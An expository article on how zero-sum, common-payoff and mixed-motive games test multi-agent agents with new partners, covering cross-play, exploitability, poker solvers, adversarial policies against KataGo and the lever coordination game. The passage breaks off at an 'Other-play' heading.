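# How Zero-Sum, Common-Payoff and Mixed-Motive Games Test an Agent's Ability to Play with New Partners

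## Three kinds of incentive, and what changes with a new partner

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers mostly develop such agents in games such as chess, Go, poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi, simulated kitchens and board games of negotiation. An agent usually learns alongside a small set of other agents, often copies of itself, and later has to play with new partners. Here a partner is any other agent in the game, including an opponent, and a new partner is one the agent did not meet in training. How well the agent plays with a new partner depends a good deal on the incentives. A poker program must avoid losing money to a stranger, a kitchen robot has to work out who fetches the onions, and a negotiator needs a deal on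 acceptable terms.

### Games, policies and equilibria

A game, in the sense of game theory, consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. For two players with a few actions each, a payoff matrix holds everything. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, give the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules:

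| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences, including preferences between gambles. They have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change that player's preferences.

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives a player's action, or the odds of each action, for every history the player can observe. The driving game lasts only one move, so a policy is just a probability of keeping left. A best response to the other players' policies is a policy that earns the most against them. If the oncoming driver keeps left seven times in ten, keeping left earns 0.7 on average and keeping right earns 0.3, so the best response is to keep left always. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player,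 in which each is a best response to the rest. The driving game has three: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin to choose a side. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium because keeping left and keeping right earn the same against a driver who does so, but each driver then earns only 0.5 on average.

A lone decision-maker can look for an optimal policy. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that this notion loses its meaning once other agents act too, because the best policy then depends on theirs. Equilibrium only partly replaces it, by describing policies that no player would want to change if the others kept theirs. A driver who knows every equilibrium still does not know which side to take when a stranger approaches, because both drivers keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria.

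Most games that researchers give to learning agents last for many steps. The usual model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Zhang, in *A Gentle Introduction to MARL*, credits to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. At each step the game is in some state, and all the players act. Each player's reward and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state depend on the current state and everybody's actions. A player's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. In a Markov game for the two drivers, the state would be the positions of their cars on the road, and at each step a driver could edge left, edge right or hold course. A driver could then watch where the other car is drifting and adjust, which the one-move table does not allow. Often the players see only part of the state, as in poker, and then a policy has to work from the history of what its player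 has seen.

### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, one of the smallest examples, two players each show one side of a coin. One takes both coins if the sides match, and the other takes both if they differ. A player who predictably shows heads loses to anyone who notices, and in the only equilibrium both players choose at random, with equal probability of heads and tails. The category is informative mainly for two players because, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown remark, any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoff cancels out everyone else's.

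In a common-payoff game all players receive the same payoff from every outcome, as the two drivers do. In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Bach or Stravinsky (older books call it Battle of the Sexes) is a standard case. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
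| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The same labels carry over to Markov games, where the condition on the payoffs has to hold for the rewards in every state.

The drivers and the concert-goers both face a coordination problem, meaning that their game has several equilibria and they do badly if they aim at different ones. Coordination problems therefore occur in both common-payoff and mixed-motive games, but not in every game of either class. *Review of Strategic Situations*, a short catalogue of two-by-two matrices, includes a common-payoff game in which both players receive 3 or 4 if the row player picks the top row and 1 or 2 if she picks the bottom one, and the right-hand column always gives the higher of the two payoffs. Each player has one action that is best whatever the other does, so even two strangers would get 4 each. The prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game, has a single equilibrium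 if the players meet only once. It is difficult because it is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate.

Being flexible with a new partner is harmless in a pure coordination problem, but it can be exploited when the problem also involves a conflict of interest. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare the two situations in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. Drivers who get a chance to converge on a side of the road can take whichever comes up first, since both sides are equally good, and an accommodating driver gives up nothing. A concert-goer who will accept any joint plan ends up at the concert the other person prefers every time, if the other person insists.

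The term "coordination" has several meanings in this literature. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use "pure coordination game" as another name for any common-payoff game, which would include the game with payoffs from 1 to 4, where nobody has anything to coordinate. Stastny and colleagues use "pure coordination" for matching games like the drivers', in which there are several best outcomes and a mixture of them fails. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) uses "coordination" for the common-payoff component of an arbitrary game. It is safer to use "common-payoff" to describe the incentives and "coordination problem" to describe a surplus of equilibria.

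### Where the classification comes from

The threefold division goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. When he wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, theorists divided games into zero-sum and nonzero-sum and knew far more about the zero-sum ones. Schelling (1980) objected that this division hides the opposite extreme, in which the players win or lose together. He proposed treating pure conflict and pure common interest as limiting cases, with most of what matters in between.

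His example was Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each having to decide whether to get off at the next station. The game is zero-sum if Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one. It is pure coordination if both win by getting off at the same station, whichever it is. It is mixed-motive if both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at another. In every version the trains and choices are the same and each man has to guess what the other expects him to do, but the payoffs change what he uses that guess for.

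Schelling also gave the scheme a geometric form. Plot every outcome of a two-player game as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in a game of pure common interest they lie on a rising one. In everything else at least one pair of points slopes up and at least one pair slopes down. He noticed that English has "partners" for people on the rising line and "opponents" for people on the falling one but no good word for the relation in between, and he settled on "mixed-motive". The mixture is in the player's relation to the other player; the player may be perfectly clear about what he wants. (Schelling's own name for the case of fully shared interests was "coordination game", the broad use of the term again.)

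He also warned that a purely common-payoff or zero-sum game can easily become a mixed one, a point designers of test environments might still heed. If one of two partners with identical interests can threaten to wreck the project unless the other pays him, their interests conflict after all. If a chess player can offer his opponent money to resign, the two have room to bargain. The class of a game therefore depends on everything the players can do, including making threats and side payments, and a rulebook may not list all of it.

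We can estimate how common each class is by taking the smallest interesting games, with two players and two actions each, and keeping only the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 matrices. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) explains that treating matrices as the same game if they differ only in the order of the rows or columns leaves 144, and also ignoring which player is which leaves 78. Goforth and Robinson arranged the 144 in a "periodic table" of twelve rows and twelve columns, in which two games are neighbours if swapping two outcomes that one player ranks next to each other turns one game into the other. *TMGBench* (2024) uses the table to test language models on all 144 games instead of the three or four famous ones.

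Of the 144 games, six are pure conflict and six are pure common interest, because for any ranking of the outcomes by the row player, exactly one ranking by the column player reverses it completely and exactly one matches it completely. The other 132 games are mixed. Thirty of these are mixed only in a weak sense, because both players rank the same outcome first and disagree only about the rest.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, used this table to argue that situations of pure conflict are rare among possible games. They believed such situations are also rare in the world, though counting matrices cannot establish that. With a third player, they added, some pair almost always has an opportunity to cooperate, if only against the third. To compare this with what machine-learning researchers had been working on, they sorted multi-agent papers by type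 of incentive, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" as a rough proxy, and counted how often each field cited each type. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

The imbalance had a decent reason. Two-player zero-sum games are unusually tractable because a player can compute a strategy with a guaranteed worst-case result, and it does not matter which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. But the count is now out of date. Dafoe and colleagues already saw the field turning towards Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked as they wrote, and their figures predate the contests in which language-model agents negotiate with strangers.

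### Splitting a game into a common part and a conflict part

Mixed-motive games make up nearly the whole table, so it helps to be able to say how a given one is mixed. For two players there is an exact way. Write $A$ for the matrix of the row player's payoffs and $B$ for the column player's, and define

$$C = \frac{A+B}{2}, \qquad Z = \frac{A-B}{2}.$$

The row player's payoff is then $C + Z$ and the column player's is $C - Z$. $C$ is a common-payoff game because both players receive the same amount, and $Z$ is a zero-sum game because one player gains what the other loses. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves that every two-player game splits this way and that the split is unique. If a game had two different splits, the difference between their common-payoff parts would be both common-payoff and zero-sum, and the only such game pays both players nothing.

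The prisoner's dilemma shows what the split is good for. Each player either cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each; a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. From one player's side the split looks like this:

| Own action | Partner's action | Payoff | Common part | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
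| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the common part, cooperation gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does: 3 against 2.5 if the partner cooperates, and 2.5 against 1 if the partner defects. In the conflict part, defection is better by 2.5 in either case. When the two parts are added, defection is better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. The players of a prisoner's dilemma therefore have a common interest in cooperating, but the incentive to get ahead of the other player is larger. In *Classification by decomposition*, Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021) used such comparisons to classify symmetric two-by-two games. They argue that the well-known games differ in which of the common incentives the conflict is strong enough to override, and they offer evolutionary simulations as preliminary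 support.

The split was used earlier to divide gains. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) reviews Kalai and Kalai's "coco value" (short for cooperative and competitive), in which the players choose the outcome that is best in the common part and then one pays the other the value of the conflict part. In the dilemma above, the best common outcome is 3 and the conflict part is worth 0 to either side, so the players cooperate and neither pays the other. The scheme requires transferable payoffs and a way to enforce the deal, and strangers in a game often have neither.

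These numbers should be read with caution because they depend on the units of payoff. In Matching Pennies, for example, doubling the column player's payoffs leaves her preferences and every best response unchanged. But the payoffs when the coins match become 1 and −2, so the common part, which is their average, is −0.5. When the coins differ, it is +0.5. By this measure the players now share an interest in mismatching, though the game is still one of pure conflict. In most machine-learning environments, the designer fixes the units by awarding every player the same kind of points. People, and firms that deploy agents, have no such agreed units.

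Best responses alone do not determine a game's class either. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) identifies games that are strategically equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. A simple example is a dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The 3 a player receives depends only on the partner's action, so removing it changes neither player's best response. Each player then simply loses 1 by cooperating. Adding the partner's loss to each player's own gives a common-payoff game, and subtracting it gives a zero-sum game. Defection is always the best response in all three games, so an agent that learns only best responses would treat them alike. For anyone interested in how well the pair does, the games differ, because only in the original dilemma are both players better off when they both cooperate than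 when they both defect.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot tests

Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself, or together with the agents it will be scored with. It takes few resources and can produce very strong play, but the final score may not show how well the agent plays with new partners. Suppose two engineers run the same learning program on the driving game, and one run learns to drive on the left while the other learns to drive on the right. Both engineers report a perfect score of 1, but when they exchange partners, the score falls to 0.

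The exchange is called cross-play: scoring agents from separate training runs with one another. For two players, *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) defines the cross-play score of two runs as

$$XP = \frac{J(f_1, s_2) + J(f_2, s_1)}{2},$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $f$ and $s$ are the policies that a run has produced for the first and the second seat in the game, and the index gives the run. The formula averages over both seatings because the two roles may differ. If a run of the driving program is equally likely to settle on either side, its self-play score is always 1 and its expected cross-play score with an independent run is 0.5, no better than tossing coins. Researchers often lay the results out as a grid, with one training run per row and per column. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reads such grids by comparing the diagonal,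 where agents meet the partners they trained with, with the average of all the other cells. For agents that had learned side by side with one partner, the high scores were on the diagonal.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the gap between diagonal and off-diagonal scores no longer has this meaning. The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so their average is zero however skilled the players are. A more useful measure is exploitability, which is how much a policy loses, relative to the value of the game, against its worst-case opponent.

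A test is zero-shot if the agent meets its new partners without further training. The agent can still react to them during play, because its policy takes the history of play as input. *Expected Return Symmetries* uses the term zero-shot coordination for a stricter research problem, which it credits to Hu and colleagues (2020). In that problem, the designers agree in advance on a learning rule but not on anything arbitrary, such as random seeds. Each designer then trains an agent separately, and the resulting agents play together. These partners are less unfamiliar than a human cook or a rival firm's negotiator would be, because they were trained with the same learning rule as the agent.

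### Who chooses the strangers, and whose return counts

Most of these tests fit one general formula. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over new partners. An agent with policy $\pi$ generalises well to the extent that

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim D}\left[J(\pi,\phi)\right]$$

is high, that is, to the extent that it earns a high expected return with a partner $\phi$ drawn from $D$. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) sets up its problem much like this. Partners' strategies come from a fixed distribution, the agent learns from recordings of experts playing with some of them, and at test time it has to adapt to one whose strategy was not in the recordings.

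The scores then depend on $D$, which somebody has to choose. If nine drivers in ten keep left, an agent that always keeps left scores 0.9 and one that always keeps right scores 0.1. If the test drivers come instead from a country where most people keep right, the ranking reverses, though neither agent has changed. The effect also appears outside toy cases. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) measured how often an agent's training partner and its test partner would take the same action when playing with it. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with that similarity. A good result with "unseen" partners may therefore mean only that they resembled the training partners, and it is hard to interpret without a description of the partners used in the test.

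The distribution can cover environments as well as partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) scores agents with new partners, first in familiar environments and then in new ones. In its small test game, agents that had trained across many layouts did better with new partners on an unfamiliar layout than agents that had trained with many partners on a single layout. A tester who expects hostile partners will care about the worst case rather than the average, which is the reason to measure exploitability.

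The formula also doesn't specify whose return $J$ is. In a common-payoff game this doesn't matter, because all players receive the same return. In a two-player zero-sum game $J$ has to be the agent's own return, since the total is fixed. In a mixed-motive game the choice can change which agent generalises better. Suppose every partner in $D$ always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that always defects earns 5 a game and one that always cooperates earns 3, so the defector generalises better if $J$ is the agent's own return. If $J$ is the sum of both players' payoffs, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 6, so the cooperator generalises better. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish an individual perspective, which seeks to achieve one participant's goals, from a planner's perspective, which is concerned with the welfare of the whole population. A benchmark score that is a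 single number for a mixed-motive game reflects one of these perspectives, and adding payoffs together also assumes that they are in the same units.

Testing an agent with new partners is similar to testing an image classifier on photographs held back from training. The photographs are the same for every classifier, but a partner's behaviour can depend on what the agent does. Suppose a partner cooperates until the agent defects, then defects in every later round. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates sees this partner cooperate every time and earns 30. An agent that always defects sees it cooperate once and defect nine times, and earns 14.

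As long as $D$ stays fixed, this is only a complication, since finding the best policy against a known mixture of partners is still a single-agent problem. But $D$ will often change. Schelling cites the economist Carl Kaysen's remark that in a game of strategy no player can behave as if the actions of the others were given. Partners may learn, and the people who deploy them will take into account the agents already in use. If negotiating agents that always give way become common, everyone else gains by deploying agents that insist on their own terms. The population of easygoing strangers with whom the first agents scored well then no longer exists.

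## Two-player poker and Go: a strategy that is safe against any opponent

Every two-player zero-sum game has a policy that guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, even one that knows the policy. Poker programs have come close to such policies, but Go programs turned out to be much further from them than their playing strength suggested.

### The minimax theorem

Let $x$ be the row player's policy, $y$ the column player's, and $u(x,y)$ the row player's expected payoff. The column player loses what the row player wins, so he wants $u$ to be as low as possible. Suppose the row player has to reveal her policy before he chooses his. She should pick the policy with the best worst case, which earns her $\max_x \min_y u(x,y)$. If he has to reveal his policy first, she earns $\min_y \max_x u(x,y)$. Going first looks like a handicap, but John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it costs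 nothing, provided that each player has finitely many actions and may choose among them at random:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. A row policy that reaches the maximum on the left earns at least $v$ against every opponent, and a column policy that reaches the minimum on the right never concedes more than $v$. Any such pair of policies forms a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can improve on $v$ against the other's policy. Conversely, every equilibrium policy guarantees its player a result at least as good as $v$.

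In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who had to reveal a single fixed action would lose every time, so the theorem fails without randomness. Suppose instead that the row player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Her average score is $p-s$ against rock, $s-r$ against paper and $r-p$ against scissors. These averages sum to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and an opponent who knows her policy will choose an action that makes her average negative. All three are zero only if $r=p=s=1/3$, so the most she can guarantee is 0, and only the uniform policy guarantees it. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the opponent, because they don't reveal her next action.

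### Why equilibrium players need no shared convention

Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, but many zero-sum games have several, and two players might have learned different ones. Suppose that $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y).$$

The first inequality holds because $x$ is a best response to $y$, so $x'$ cannot earn more against $y$. The second holds because the column player wants $u$ low and $y'$ is his best response to $x'$, so $y$ cannot make $u$ lower than $y'$ does. The other two follow from the same steps with the equilibria swapped. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal.

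So $(x,y')$ is also an equilibrium. Against $y'$, the row player can earn at most $u(x',y')$, and $x$ earns exactly that. Against $x$, the column player can't reduce the row player's payoff below $u(x,y)$, and $y'$ reduces it to exactly that. By the same argument, $(x',y)$ is an equilibrium too.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action, "stone", that beats scissors, loses to paper and ties with rock. One training run may learn to play rock a third of the time and never stone, while another may learn the reverse. Both are equilibrium policies, and they average 0 against each other, just as each does against a copy of itself. Equilibrium players trained separately therefore don't need to agree on anything before they play each other.

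The proof depends on one player wanting the other's payoff to be low, so it does not apply to the two drivers, whose separately learned conventions can clash. With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds even in a zero-sum game, because two players may gain at the third's expense.

### Measuring the distance from safety

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. For a policy $x$ of the row player,

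$$\mathrm{expl}(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y).$$

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any other. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses 0.25 a round on average to an opponent who always plays paper, so her exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. If one seat is better than the other, the value differs by seat, and researchers usually average over both.

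The formula requires finding the worst-case opponent, a hard optimisation problem that nobody can solve exactly in a very large game. Researchers instead use the most damaging opponent they can find, whose winnings give a lower bound on what the worst-case opponent could win. A small lower bound may mean that the policy is safe, or that the search missed a more damaging opponent.

### Poker: one near-solution and one famous match

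In heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and bets on how they will combine with five shared ones. In the limit version the rules fix the size of each bet. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that this version was "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution is a policy that, when played from the start of the game, secures at least the game's value against any opponent. They also confirmed that the dealer has an advantage, so the value is positive for the dealer and negative for the other player.

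*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* describes the computation, which the program Cepheus ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. The game has more than $10^{14}$ information sets, each a group of situations that the player to move cannot tell apart because they differ only in cards she cannot see. Cepheus uses a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and keeps a running total, called the regret, for every action at every information set. The regret is how much more the action would have earned than the policy in use did. In the next round, the program plays each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative regrets. For instance, if it plays rock against paper, it gets −1, where paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1. The regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so it next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors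 with probability 2/3. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the policies used approaches an equilibrium, even if the latest policy keeps changing.

Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)* gives the remaining exploitability as 0.000986 big blinds a game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets, so a perfect opponent would win about one big blind every thousand hands. A lifetime of play would be too short to distinguish this strategy from an exact solution, which is why the game is called "essentially" solved.

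No-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount up to all their chips, is far too large for this treatment. Earlier programs grouped similar hands and bet sizes together, solved the smaller game and used its solution in the real one. *DeepStack* (2017) reports tests of such programs using "local best response". This method uses a program's action probabilities to estimate which hands it is likely to hold, then picks the reply that would be best if nobody bet again. Programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition were four times as exploitable as a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, by giving up half a big blind and a whole one alternately, so the programs were losing about three. An equilibrium of the simplified game evidently gave little protection in the full one. Against the DeepStack program, the same method lost more than 0.35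 big blinds per hand. This test cannot show whether DeepStack was much less exploitable or could be exploited only by a cleverer search.

The best-known result came in January 2017, when the program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days and won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus first computes a blueprint for the whole game, then works out finer details during play. According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic strategy was to hunt for weaknesses, while another part of the program repaired weaknesses during the match. The match was thus a kind of worst-case test, but a limited one, because only four people searched for weaknesses, they had 20 days, and the program's policy kept changing.

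### Adversarial policies against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. Nothing is hidden, and chance plays no part. The game is still too large to solve. The strongest programs learn by self-play, and there is no proof that they approach an equilibrium.

Self-play can go wrong even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. If each new copy of a player learns only to beat the previous copy, the copies cycle through rock, paper and scissors. Each new copy beats its predecessor in every round but still has the maximum exploitability of 1. Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade in games like Go as skill increases. If so, a player good enough to beat professionals should rarely lose to weak players.

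*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a tree search to examine possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before a move. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached a position with KataGo to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started with random play and trained against older, weaker versions of KataGo before moving on to the latest, whose search was then gradually increased.

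The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. Because this could be seen as a technicality, Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

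Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which they judge KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

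These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is 0.5. A program that loses 97.3% of its games scores an average of 0.027, so its exploitability is at least 0.473. The maximum is 0.5, which is the exploitability of a program that always resigns on its first move.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the attackers, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts his strength at about sixth-dan amateur, which is highly skilled but not professional. Other players have repeated the attack against the Go programs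 ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The adversary itself transferred less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had trained only on KataGo and still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves in those games.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. Over the following months, the original adversary's win rate fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

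Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to settle whether a more determined defence would hold. They tested later KataGo networks, which had seen many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds of an arms race, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then an adversary against the latest KataGo. Finally, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

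| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries captured rings of stones. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

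The defences blocked known attacks using little computing power, and after nine rounds KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. They also made new attacks harder to find. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Exploitability measures how a program does against its worst possible opponent, however hard that opponent is to find. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computing power an attacker needs, which may matter more to someone deploying a program. By either standard, KataGo remained weak in positions that amateurs learn to handle easily.

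Researchers disagree about the cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* treats rings as long-range patterns that the usual architecture handles badly, and proposes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training against an opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. Their transformer result is evidence against a purely architectural explanation, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. As possible remedies, they suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium.

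KataGo has since adopted transformers. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is evidence of greater strength in ordinary positions, but KataGo was already very strong in those when the first adversary beat it.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against KataGo by two games to one. He had a two-stone head start, and even a perfect player might lose after giving him that, so his win, unlike the attacks above, is weak evidence that KataGo is exploitable. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the head start put Shin 18.5 points ahead in the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and he won by 11.5 points after avoiding complicated fights. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes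 first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done so years earlier.

In an August livestream, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark agrees with Pelrine's experience, but it isn't a test result.

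### Safety and profit are different goals

Even a true equilibrium policy may not win much against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy averages 0 against a player who always chooses rock, while paper would win every round. In poker, an equilibrium policy profits from some blunders, such as folding an unbeatable hand, but it does not adapt to exploit each opponent's habits.

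Suppose an agent believes that its opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is the best response and earns 0.25 a round, but an opponent who expects paper will play scissors and win every time. Between the uniform policy and constant paper there are compromises:

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average if the belief is right | Average in the worst case |
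|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Each row shows the strategy that earns the most from the predicted opponent for a given level of risk. The early gains require only two units of risk for each unit of profit, but the last step, from 0.17 to 0.25, requires eight.

How far the agent should depart from the uniform policy depends on how confident it is in its belief about the opponent. Let $q$ be the probability that the belief is right, and suppose that otherwise the opponent knows the agent's policy and plays the best response to it. The uniform policy is then best if $q$ is below 2/3, the policy that never plays scissors is best between 2/3 and 8/9, and constant paper is best above 8/9. An agent that cannot estimate $q$ can instead limit its exploitability and choose the policy within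 that limit that does best if the belief is right.

An opponent can fake a habit to mislead an agent that watches before deciding in order to learn $q$. If the agent plays the uniform policy while it watches, every action earns the opponent 0 on average, so the opponent can favour rock for a hundred rounds with no expected loss. If the agent then switches to constant paper, the opponent can switch to scissors and win 1 a round until the agent notices.

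KataGo and the ring-capturing adversary from Wang and colleagues show the same trade-off. The adversary is close to a pure exploiter, with a policy fitted to a weakness in one opponent. It beats KataGo, which is far stronger than any human, but loses to amateurs.

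## The lever game and Hanabi: conventions that a stranger does not share

Players in a common-payoff game often need a shared convention, unlike equilibrium players in a two-player zero-sum game. A convention is an arbitrary choice among equally good ways of coordinating, and it fails with a partner who has chosen differently.

### Ten levers without labels

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the problem with a one-move game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. If they pull the same lever, each receives 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the remaining one. The players cannot talk beforehand, and the levers have no names or colours that both would recognise.

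An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0 and earns that reward in every training game. Each training run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so agents from two different runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, the same as if they chose among the nine at random. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9 every time. Its reward is lower, but it is the only lever that two strangers can both single out, because the other nine are interchangeable.

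Compromising between the two approaches doesn't help. If both players pull the odd lever with probability $p$ and otherwise choose at random among the nine, they earn on average

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This is 0.11 at $p=0$, dips to about 0.10 near $p=0.11$, and rises to 0.9 at $p=1$. Strangers should choose the odd lever even if it pays much less than the others, as long as it pays more than 1/9.

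People often solve such problems with the help of labels. In Schelling's well-known example, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each guess where the other will go, and both may head for a famous landmark. Such an option, called a focal point, stands out for reasons that both people share, even if the payoffs do not favour it. If one full-pay lever were red and the rest grey, two people would probably both pull the red one and earn 1.0. Hu and colleagues exclude such clues by assuming that the designers of the two agents share no labels. The odd lever stands out by its payoff alone, so any program that knows the rules can find it.

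### Other-play

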